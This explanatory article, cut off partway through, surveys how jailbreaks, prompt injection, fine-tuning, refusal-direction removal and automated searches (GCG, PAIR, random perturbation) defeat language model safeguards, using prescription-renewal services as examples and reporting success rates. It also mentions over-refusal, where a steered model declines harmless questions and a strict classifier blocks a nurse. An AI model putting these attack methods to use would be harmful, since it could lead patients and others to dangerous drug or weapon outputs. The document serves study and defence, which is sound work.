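# How adversarial attacks defeat language model safeguards in medical, dispensing and other high-stakes advice

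## Safeguards, attackers and settings

An adversarial attack on a language model is an attempt to make the model give an answer that its developer, or the company that built a product on it, meant it to withhold. Most attackers use only text. They reword a request, wrap it in a story or hide an instruction in a document that the model will process, and some use a program to try thousands of wordings until one works. An attack on a chatbot that writes marketing copy may embarrass the company, but an attack can lead to physical harm when the answer concerns a dose of medicine, a renewed prescription, a pathogen or a toxic chemical.

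### The model and its safeguards

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, often hundreds of times for one answer. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same message can get a careful answer once and a dangerous one the next time. It therefore makes more sense to speak of the probability of an unsafe answer than to call a model safe or unsafe.

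Developers first train the model to predict text from the internet, which gives it some abilities they do not want it to have. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers next train the model on ideal answers and then on human comparisons of answers, partly to curb harmful output. Refusal training is the part of this training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers do it with examples, with feedback from people or other models, or by training the model to reason about written rules.

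A company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the software places before the user's message. The company might use it to tell the model that it works for a pharmacy and should discuss only pharmacy matters. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached document as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

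A safeguard is anything meant to stop the model, or the product around it, from causing harm. Several kinds operate outside the model. One is a classifier, a separate model that rates the user's message or the draft answer and blocks whatever it rates as dangerous. The operator chooses how strict the classifier is. A very strict one will also block a nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. This failure is called over-refusal, whether it occurs in a classifier or in the model itself.

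A structural limit is a rule in ordinary software that no wording can change. If the software checks every renewal request against a fixed list of permitted drugs, an opioid that is not on the list will not go out, however persuasive the message. The list cannot show whether a permitted drug still suits a particular patient. That requires human review, in which a person checks the model's output before or after it takes effect. The Utah Medical Board (2026), in a letter objecting to automated refills, argued that every refill requires a new assessment of doses, side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. Such review takes up clinicians' time, which automation is meant to save.

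### Jailbreak, prompt injection and ordinary error

A pharmacy chain might run a renewal assistant, which is a language model with a system prompt. A patient logs in, names a drug that a physician has already prescribed and answers some health questions. The assistant either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Software outside the model restricts the assistant to a fixed list of drugs and prevents it from changing a dose.

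A patient's physician stopped a drug last month because it was harming her kidneys. She felt better on it, so she tells the assistant that the prescription still stands and that her last blood test was normal, and the assistant renews the drug. This is a jailbreak, an input a user gives a model to get what its safeguards should withhold. The patient is both the attacker and the person harmed, unless she passes the pills on to someone else. Refusal training does little here, because a renewal would be reasonable on the facts she supplied. Her lie tests any safeguard that checks her story against a source she does not control, such as a pharmacy record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers a safeguard of this kind for a real renewal service, a requirement that it have access to the patient's existing health record.

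Other jailbreaks change how a request is presented without changing its facts. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention role-play, hypothetical framing and unusual phrasing in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a viewpoint article on health systems. A patient tests refusal training directly if she admits that her physician stopped the drug, then tries one framing after another until the assistant renews it.

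A second patient is honest. He installed a browser extension, a small add-on that can read and alter web pages, because it promised discount codes. Its author earns a commission on renewals. After the patient presses "send", the extension adds a line to his message, unseen by him, that tells the assistant to skip the health questions. The assistant therefore never asks about the new symptom that would have stopped the renewal. This is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or the operator (the company that runs the service) slips instructions into the model's input. The extension's author is the attacker, and the patient is the one harmed. The system would have to distinguish the attacker's words from the patient's, which is hard because the added line arrives inside the patient's own message with nothing to mark its origin. A structural limit would help more here. If ordinary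 software blocked every renewal that lacked a completed questionnaire, the added line would achieve nothing.

The last case has no attacker. An honest patient with an uncompromised browser mentions that she has started a second drug. It interacts dangerously with the first, but the assistant renews the first anyway. This ordinary error harms her, and the case tests the model's medical competence and the human review behind it. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy of attacks.

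Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports two concerns about letting an AI system renew real prescriptions. One was that patients with substance use disorders might manipulate the system, and the other was that it might miss clinical cues or drug interactions that a physician would catch. Better medical knowledge would help the system catch interactions but do little about a patient who lies about her history.

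Security researchers define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. Under this definition, a user who overrides the system prompt is also injecting, and a jailbreak can be a form of prompt injection. Goh and colleagues also count some attacks by users as injection but treat jailbreaking as related and distinct. In medicine there is a good reason to reserve "prompt injection" for attacks by outsiders, because readers can then tell from the term whether the patient was the attacker or the victim.

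### Brittleness

An accuracy test on typical questions measures ordinary error, but it can miss attacks almost entirely because it doesn't measure brittleness. Brittleness is a large rise in the chance of an unsafe answer caused by rewording a request without changing its substance.

To make that exact, take a request r, and let p(r) be the probability that the model answers it unsafely. Let S(r) be the set of all rewordings of r that keep its substance: the same drug, the same stated facts, the same thing asked for. The brittleness of the model on r is the largest rise in that probability over the whole set:

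B(r) = max over x in S(r) of [ p(x) − p(r) ]

A value of 0 means the model does no worse on any rewording than on the original. A value near 1 means the model nearly always handles the original safely but nearly always fails on its worst rewording.

A model can have a very low average error rate and still have a brittleness close to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request can be worded in 10,000 ways. The model gives an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time on 9,999 of them and 90% of the time on the remaining one. Its average error rate is about 0.11%, but its brittleness is 0.899. A hospital that tried 100 of these wordings at random would have a 1% chance of including the bad one, so it would very probably conclude that the model errs about once in a thousand answers. That conclusion is roughly right for patients who type whatever comes to mind.

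An attacker searches for a wording that breaks the model, needs to find it only once, and can then reuse it or post it online. In everyday use the gap between the average and the maximum is even wider than in the example, because the wordings that break a model may be ones that no honest patient would produce, and an average over real traffic gives them almost no weight. Goh and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a lethal dose, which a model may refuse in normal spelling but answer after a change to a few characters that a human reader would hardly notice. They do not report a measured rate for this.

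Applying the definition takes judgement about what counts as "substance". The kidney patient's lie changes the stated facts, so it is not a rewording, and it could still mislead a model with no brittleness. A claim to be a nurse is harder to classify, because it may change which answer is appropriate. Nobody can compute the maximum in practice, because there are far too many rewordings to try. A search that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.6 shows that the brittleness is at least 0.599. But a search may find nothing just because the searcher was unlucky or gave up early.

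### What the attacker can reach

The success of a search depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. The main divide is between attackers who have the model's weights and those who can only send it messages. The weights are the numbers set during training, and together with the program that runs them, they make up the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a particular answer, and use that to guide the search for an input that works. He can also retrain the model briefly to remove its refusals, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. They point out that some companies let customers retrain a hosted model through a public interface, so retraining does not always require a download. When the attacker runs the model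 on his own machine, he also faces no outside classifier, human reviewer or limit on the number of attempts.

An attacker who can only send messages has to infer how the system works from its responses. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which gives a search program much more information than the text alone. The operator can check identities, limit the number of requests and close accounts that show unusual activity. The security literature calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" when the attacker has minimal knowledge, and "gray-box" when the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between.

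The browser extension fits neither description well. Its author doesn't need the model's weights or an account with the pharmacy, only access to the text before it reaches the model. Goh and colleagues describe a clinical version, in which an attacker plants instructions in an outside document or imported note that a hospital's documentation system later feeds to the model.

Which attackers matter most depends on what they want. An attacker who wants dangerous information may need only a downloaded model with its refusals removed, provided the model contains that information. If he wants a drug, a downloaded model can give him only text. The service controls the connection to the pharmacy, so he must eventually get a message past its safeguards, though he may well practise on an open model first.

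### Advisory and dispensing settings

In an advisory setting, a person uses the model's answer to make a decision, while in a dispensing setting the model's output can itself lead to a drug being issued. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah renewals, also works in an advisory setting. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company runs a nationwide telehealth platform where patients consult an AI and then a physician. If the AI says something dangerous, the physician has a chance to catch it. Not every advisory setting has this safeguard. A person at home who asks a general chatbot about a dose has no professional checking the answer.

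The dispensing case is an app from Nolla Health, a New York company running a pilot in Utah. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app is structurally limited to eight topical medicines, so even a complete jailbreak could only produce a prescription for an acne cream or gel. Nolla's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the matter, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

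A product's setting depends on when a human reviews its output, and this can change while the model stays the same. For Nolla's first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out, so in practice the app is still giving advice. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly afterward. Later, a physician will check at least 10% of them once a month. A pharmacist remains involved throughout, and the prescription record shows that an AI initiated the order.

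The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases to move from one phase to the next. It must also catch every "hard stop", a case that should go straight to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. These are sensible tests for ordinary error, but their results depend on which patients use the app. If none of those patients tried to fool it, the app could pass both tests and still be very easy to fool.

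## What refusal training changes inside a model

A model can already answer dangerous questions before its refusal training begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two open models without refusal training, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful. For the versions with refusal training, the figures were 0% and 2.1%. This very large change in behaviour came from a fairly small change inside the models.

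### How developers train refusal

When developers train refusal with examples, they adjust the model's weights until refusals of harmful requests become likely. When they train it with feedback, a second program learns to predict which answers people, or another model, will prefer. It gives each answer a score, the reward, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In its usual form this stage maximises

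average reward(x, y) − β · D( new model ‖ old model )

where x is the request and y the answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is 0 when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises such movement. Without the penalty, a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

Nothing in this formula rewards the model for losing information. A refusal gets the same reward whether or not the model could have answered, and the penalty favours the smallest change. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) therefore describes safety training as changing how often a model uses abilities that it keeps. The idea comes from research on reasoning tasks, so applying it to safety is an analogy. The direct evidence comes from experiments that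 bring back the dangerous answers without teaching them to the model.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that a refusal would conflict with the first two. One attack in the paper tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation.

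The second reason is mismatched generalisation, which means that refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than the original training. A large model learns ciphers, rare languages and computer encodings from internet text, but its refusal examples are mostly in ordinary prose. If someone encodes a harmful request, the model may be able to read and answer it without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

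Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the best models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find a model's faults). Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The cheerful opening raised GPT-4's figure to 22%, while a plain greeting in the same place raised it only to 6%. GPT-4 answered 25% when told not to use common refusal phrases, and none when encouraged to use them. The greeting and the reversed instruction were controls, and they show that the content of the added text mattered. However, the counts are small (22% is seven requests), and Claude still answered none of the requests with the cheerful opening.

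The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from a common encoding called Base64. When the requests were encoded this way, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% because it mostly failed to understand the encoded text, so the more capable models were more vulnerable. Combining several techniques worked much better than any simple technique. On a further 317 requests, the strongest combination succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

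Those models are long out of date, so readers can infer little about current ones from the percentages. The explanation has lasted better. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers do not understand well why particular safeguards fail under particular attacks. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and admitted that their confirmation was indirect. Their explanation may also be too flexible, because researchers can assign almost any successful jailbreak to one of its two categories afterwards.

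### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues worked with open models, so they could directly measure what refusal training had changed. They fed the same harmful answers, token by token, to a model with refusal training and to its counterpart without it, and measured how much the two models' predictions diverged at each position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, which showed that refusal training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

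Some arithmetic shows why training might stop there. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two factors start at 0.5 and 0.9, so their product is 0.45. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009. The model will look very safe in an ordinary test, but an attacker who can force the first token still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

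Ordinary training data does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal partway through. In the reward stage, a model that already opens with "I cannot" almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues support this account. In the first, they began the answers of models without refusal training with the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In the second, they gave the refusal-trained Llama model the start of a harmful answer. It continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given forty. Attackers can do this with any model they run themselves, and with a hosted model if the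 service lets users write the start of the answer. Instructing the model to open cheerfully, as in Wei and colleagues' test, is an attempt to get the same effect, and some automated searches are designed to do the same.

Deeper refusal training made the model more resistant to attack, as expected if the weakness is shallow training. Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama model with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 54.9% to 11.3% when the attacker varied the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters each choice of token. It fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, when the attacker used an automated search for wording that elicits harmful answers. The model's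 general quality hardly changed.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks spread over several messages, still describes current models' safety training as shallow. It cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this and adds no new measurement of today's leading models, so the description shows only that the account remains accepted.

### A direction for refusal

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at each layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a candidate "refusal direction". They tested 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion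 weights, and found a direction that worked in each.

Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the direction controls refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

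The models kept nearly all their other abilities. After the direction was permanently removed from its weights, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama-3 dropped from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge exam and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. It lost 2.3 points on a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The experiment is probably the clearest evidence that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. The researchers gave the model no harmful answers to learn from, so whatever it then produced must already have been in the weights.

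The method requires access to the model's weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 79.2% of the time with Alibaba's Qwen 7B, but only 22.6% of the time with Llama-2 7B under that model's default system prompt. Without the system prompt, the Llama figure was 79.9%. Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

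Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of activation space, with up to five independent dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful requests, requests for unqualified professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Each set gave a different direction, and typical pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

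In practice, a single direction still describes refusal fairly well. Joad and colleagues found that pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Erasing the safety direction also removed most safety refusals, though the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. In a medical product, strengthening the direction to make the model refuse dangerous questions about doses would also make it refuse many legitimate ones.

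In at least some jailbreaks, the model detects the harm but fails to turn that detection into a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions in a model's activations for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something similar within long answers. When the marker that normally opens the model's turn was inserted at various points in an answer, a simple test on the activations there could separate harmful text from harmless text, and the separation became clearer the further the answer had run.

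### Training models to reason about the rules

The main response to these weaknesses is to train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. In principle, this training addresses both weaknesses. A model that works out what the user is requesting could apply a rule to wording that its refusal examples didn't cover, and its decision to refuse would no longer depend on the first few tokens.

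*ShallowDefend* offers some evidence on the second point, from a related design in which the model writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, then the answer. When its researchers repeated the token-by-token comparison, the divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the answer, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. They argue that this removes the single weak point of shallow training. But the fading suggests that if the model wrongly decides to comply, the training does little to stop the answer.

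Shida and colleagues at the firm Aladdin Security tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. The model had deliberative alignment as well as ordinary refusal training. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests in seven categories, from phishing to weapons, and presented them using up to three techniques, such as an expert persona or a demand that the model rate its own answer. One technique alone succeeded in one category. The best pair succeeded in five, and so did all three together.

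The paper reports these results as attack success rates of 14.3% and 71.4%. These are one-seventh and five-sevenths, so they count categories, not the share of the 70 requests that succeeded. The paper also gives a single-device result for only one of the three devices, so its claim that the model resists each device alone is hard to check. It explains the failures by saying that extra tasks use up the reasoning the model needs for its safety check. That's plausible, but the experiment measured only the answers. The test also had no comparison model without the reasoning training, so it can't show how much that training helped. It does show that one small model with such training still failed on requests that combined familiar devices.

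### How little further training removes refusal

An attacker who can retrain a model can get past its refusals without a cleverly worded prompt. Qi and colleagues took Llama-2-7B, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on 100 such requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before this training, 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the first few tokens of its answers most, as expected under the shallow account.

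Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. After Qi and colleagues trained the same model to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although a Gemma model's rate barely changed after the same training. They also tested a defence that limits how much retraining can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer. Retraining on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to 4.6% with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that retrains models for its customers could impose the limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights could leave it out.

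Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied how retraining can change the medical advice a model gives. They took 1,200 hospital discharge notes and generated a sound answer and a harmful one for each of three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful prescriptions included ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. Using 1,000 of the notes, they trained some copies of the models on the sound answers and others on the harmful ones, so any effect of retraining itself would appear in both groups. They tested the models on the remaining 200 notes.

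| Model | Further training | Recommends vaccine | Recommends dangerous drug pair | Recommends MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | Sound answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | Harmful answers | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 99.5% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Sound answers | 100.0% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Harmful answers | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

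The GPT-4o results came from a commercial retraining service on its default settings, but the attack required a lot of bad data. Its effect grew with the share of harmful examples in the training set, and for some scans levelled off only at about 75%. A few bad records in a hospital's data would therefore probably have a much smaller effect than these figures suggest.

A hospital would probably struggle to catch such a model with a standard medical exam. On one set of licensing-exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after training on the harmful prescriptions and 80.8% after training on the sound ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance stayed the same. That slightly overstates the similarity, because on a test drawn from research abstracts the harmful version scored 61.2% and the sound one 67.7%. Still, a gap like that would be hard to notice without a clean copy for comparison.

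This study measured altered advice rather than lost refusals. The models mostly gave reasonable recommendations before retraining reversed them. The attacker here is whoever trains or distributes the model, and the patient and the clinic that installs it may both be unaware of the change.

Copying a model can also fail to reproduce its safeguards. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B using only its answers to their questions. They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions and trained an open model, Llama-3 8B, on 25,000 of the answers, at an estimated cost of about $12. Then they gave 50 harmful medical requests to the original, the copy and the untouched Llama model. A classifier rated 43 of the copy's answers unsafe, compared with 33 for the original and 23 for the untouched Llama.

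The copy failed to learn Meditron's refusals because its training questions were harmless and showed little of how Meditron handles dangerous ones. The copy also became less safe than the Llama model it was built from. Qi and colleagues' result with harmless summaries suggests that retraining itself may have reduced any caution the Llama model had.

Some of Jahan and Sun's other claims are weaker. They say the copy reproduces Meditron's medical ability, but they compared the wording and meaning of answers and did not test whether the answers were correct. On one of their main similarity measures, the copy was less similar to Meditron than the untouched Llama was (0.42 against 0.50). Their safety figures also conflict. By their count, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the harmful requests, yet the classifier rated 66% of its answers unsafe. At least 26 of its 50 answers must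 have counted as both abstentions and unsafe answers, so at least one of the two measures is unreliable. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates, since the copy also had the highest share of answers rated unsafe on a larger set of 5,000 generated requests (65%, against 49% for Meditron and 48% for the untouched Llama).

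## Attacks that search automatically

Retraining gets past refusals by changing the model. An attacker who can't or doesn't change the weights must instead find an input that the existing model answers badly. They can do this by hand, as Wei and colleagues did with cheerful openings and encodings, or have a program try inputs until one works, which is called adversarial optimisation.

### What the search maximises

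Take a harmful request r. The attacker first decides what he is willing to change. He might keep the request word for word and add text after it, or he might allow any rewording. Call the set of inputs he allows A(r). The search looks for

x* = argmax over x in A(r) of P( compliant answer | x )

Here x is one candidate input, and P( compliant answer | x ) is the probability that the model responds to it with what the attacker wants. "Argmax" means the x that makes this probability largest, which is called x*. If A(r) contains only rewordings that keep the substance of the request, the increase in this probability from r to x* is the model's brittleness on r. Many attacks go beyond such rewordings by adding an invented profession or purpose for the user, so their success doesn't by itself prove brittleness.

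A program can't easily compute this probability, because a compliant answer can take countless forms and something has to judge each one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced it with something a program can compute exactly:

minimise L(x) = −log p( y* | x )

In this formula, y* is a short, fixed opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The term p( y* | x ) is the probability that the model's answer begins with y*, which is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens. The program tries to lower the loss, L, which falls as the opening becomes more likely.

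The substitution works because refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, as Qi and colleagues later measured. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that restates the request because, with a bare word of agreement, the search could find text that makes the model drop the harmful request and agree to tell a joke instead. Even with the longer opening, L is only a stand-in, because a model can agree and then write something useless. A person or another model still has to check the answers.

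### Following the gradient

If the attacker adds 20 tokens to the request and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible additions, far too many to try. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, a set of numbers that estimates how swapping any one of the added tokens for another would change the loss. The estimate is rough because a token can only be replaced whole, not changed slightly.

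Zou and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the swap that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process. An older method called AutoPrompt is nearly identical, except that it picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. When the two methods were tested on making the open model Vicuna-7B produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

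The same program can search for a universal jailbreak, a single piece of text that works on many requests and several models, by adding up the losses for all of them.

GCG needs access to the model's weights, and the text it produces usually looks like gibberish. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) points out that a filter for improbable text can easily catch it. Its success rate also varies widely between models. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, but *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) later recorded a success rate of 2% against Llama-2.

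### A second model as the attacker

That comparison came with PAIR, a different kind of search. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt. The program sends it to the target model, and the attacker uses the result to improve the prompt. The target receives each version with no record of the earlier ones. The attacker doesn't need the target's gradients or weights, only permission to send it messages. Its prompts are readable, so a filter for gibberish is much less useful against them.

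PAIR often succeeded within twenty messages. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, reports that it needs more than 250 times fewer queries than GCG. GCG's queries run on the attacker's own machine, outside any operator's limits, so this difference matters less to an attacker than it may seem. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* reports that, against the commercial models of 2023, PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini. PAIR had little success with Claude or Llama-2.

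Later work trains models specifically to attack other models. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), in a passage added later, describes attacking models trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when the target misbehaves. Some have only about a billion weights and still succeed against much larger models.

### Random variation

The crudest search doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the letters of 159 harmful requests, leaving the text readable. They sent each variant to the model and stopped at the first harmful answer or after 10,000 tries. A classifier flagged the successes, and people then checked every one.

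Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% when the attacker could try up to 100 variants, and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% with 100 variants and 89% with 10,000. The 100-variant run on GPT-4o cost about $9. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model many messages.

Either the changes to the text or the luck of repeated sampling could explain this. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times. Randomly altered requests did 3.5 to 22 times better, depending on the model, so the changes matter a lot. But few of the successful variants worked reliably. When the researchers sent the same successful text another 100 times, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They also found no meaningful pattern in which changes worked for which requests.

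Attackers can combine different families of attack. Hughes and colleagues placed a long run of example conversations, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone succeeded 6.3% of the time. Combined with random variation, they reached a 74% success rate after 274 tries. Random variation alone took about 6,000 tries to reach that rate.

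### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Attackers without access to a model's weights can still use gradient search if its results transfer from another model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a jailbreak optimised on one model to produce harmful behaviour in another. Zou and colleagues ran their search on small open models and tried the results on commercial ones. They succeeded up to 84% of the time with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% with Google's PaLM-2, but 2.1% with Claude. They suggest that the GPT rates were high because Vicuna, one of their source models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it.

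Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that jailbreaks transferred better when they worked strongly on the source model and when the two models represented text similarly in their activations. They then trained a source model on the target's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks found on that model transferred better to the target. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations as well as gaps in safety training. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the role of representations, because training on the target's answers may also make the source model resemble the target in other ways.

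The copying step is a practical worry for a medical service because it can be done with ordinary questions. Jahan and Sun copied a medical model this way for about $12. An operator who watches for harmful requests would see none while the attacker gathers his training data. The attacker could then use the copy to search for attacks for as long as he liked, and send the service only the few that worked best.

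Some transfer may also come from the requests themselves, since those that are easy to get answered by one model are usually easy with another. Hughes and colleagues ranked their 159 requests by how many tries each took to succeed, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

Recent transfer results vary widely between models and attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) ran a white-box attack called DSN against six models. With its full allowance of queries, DSN succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama-2 and 94% with GPT-3.5, but on 13% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. Another attack in the same group reached 44% with Claude Sonnet 4 and only 9% with GPT-4o. A model's resistance to one transferred attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another, and DSN's low success rates on the newer models may not reflect general progress by their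 developers.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P( at least one success in k tries ) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that blocks 99% of tries is weak against anyone who can keep asking. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 tries will succeed, and 69 tries are enough to raise the chance above 50%.

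Real test sets mix easy and hard requests, which greatly changes the result. The table shows three invented sets. In the "uniform" set, an attack has a 1% chance of success per try on every request. In the "half immune" set, the chance is 2% for half the requests and zero for the rest. The "spread" set has equal numbers of requests with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Tries per request | Uniform | Half immune | Spread |
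|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 90.8% |

The uniform and half-immune sets have the same average chance of success on a single try, but their success rates differ by 20 percentage points after 100 tries. Extra tries can't break immune requests, and some are wasted on easy requests that have already been broken. The half-immune and spread sets have almost the same success rate at 100 tries, then diverge because the spread set still has hard requests that more tries can break.

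This also explains the shape of the measured curves. Hughes and colleagues found that their attack success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

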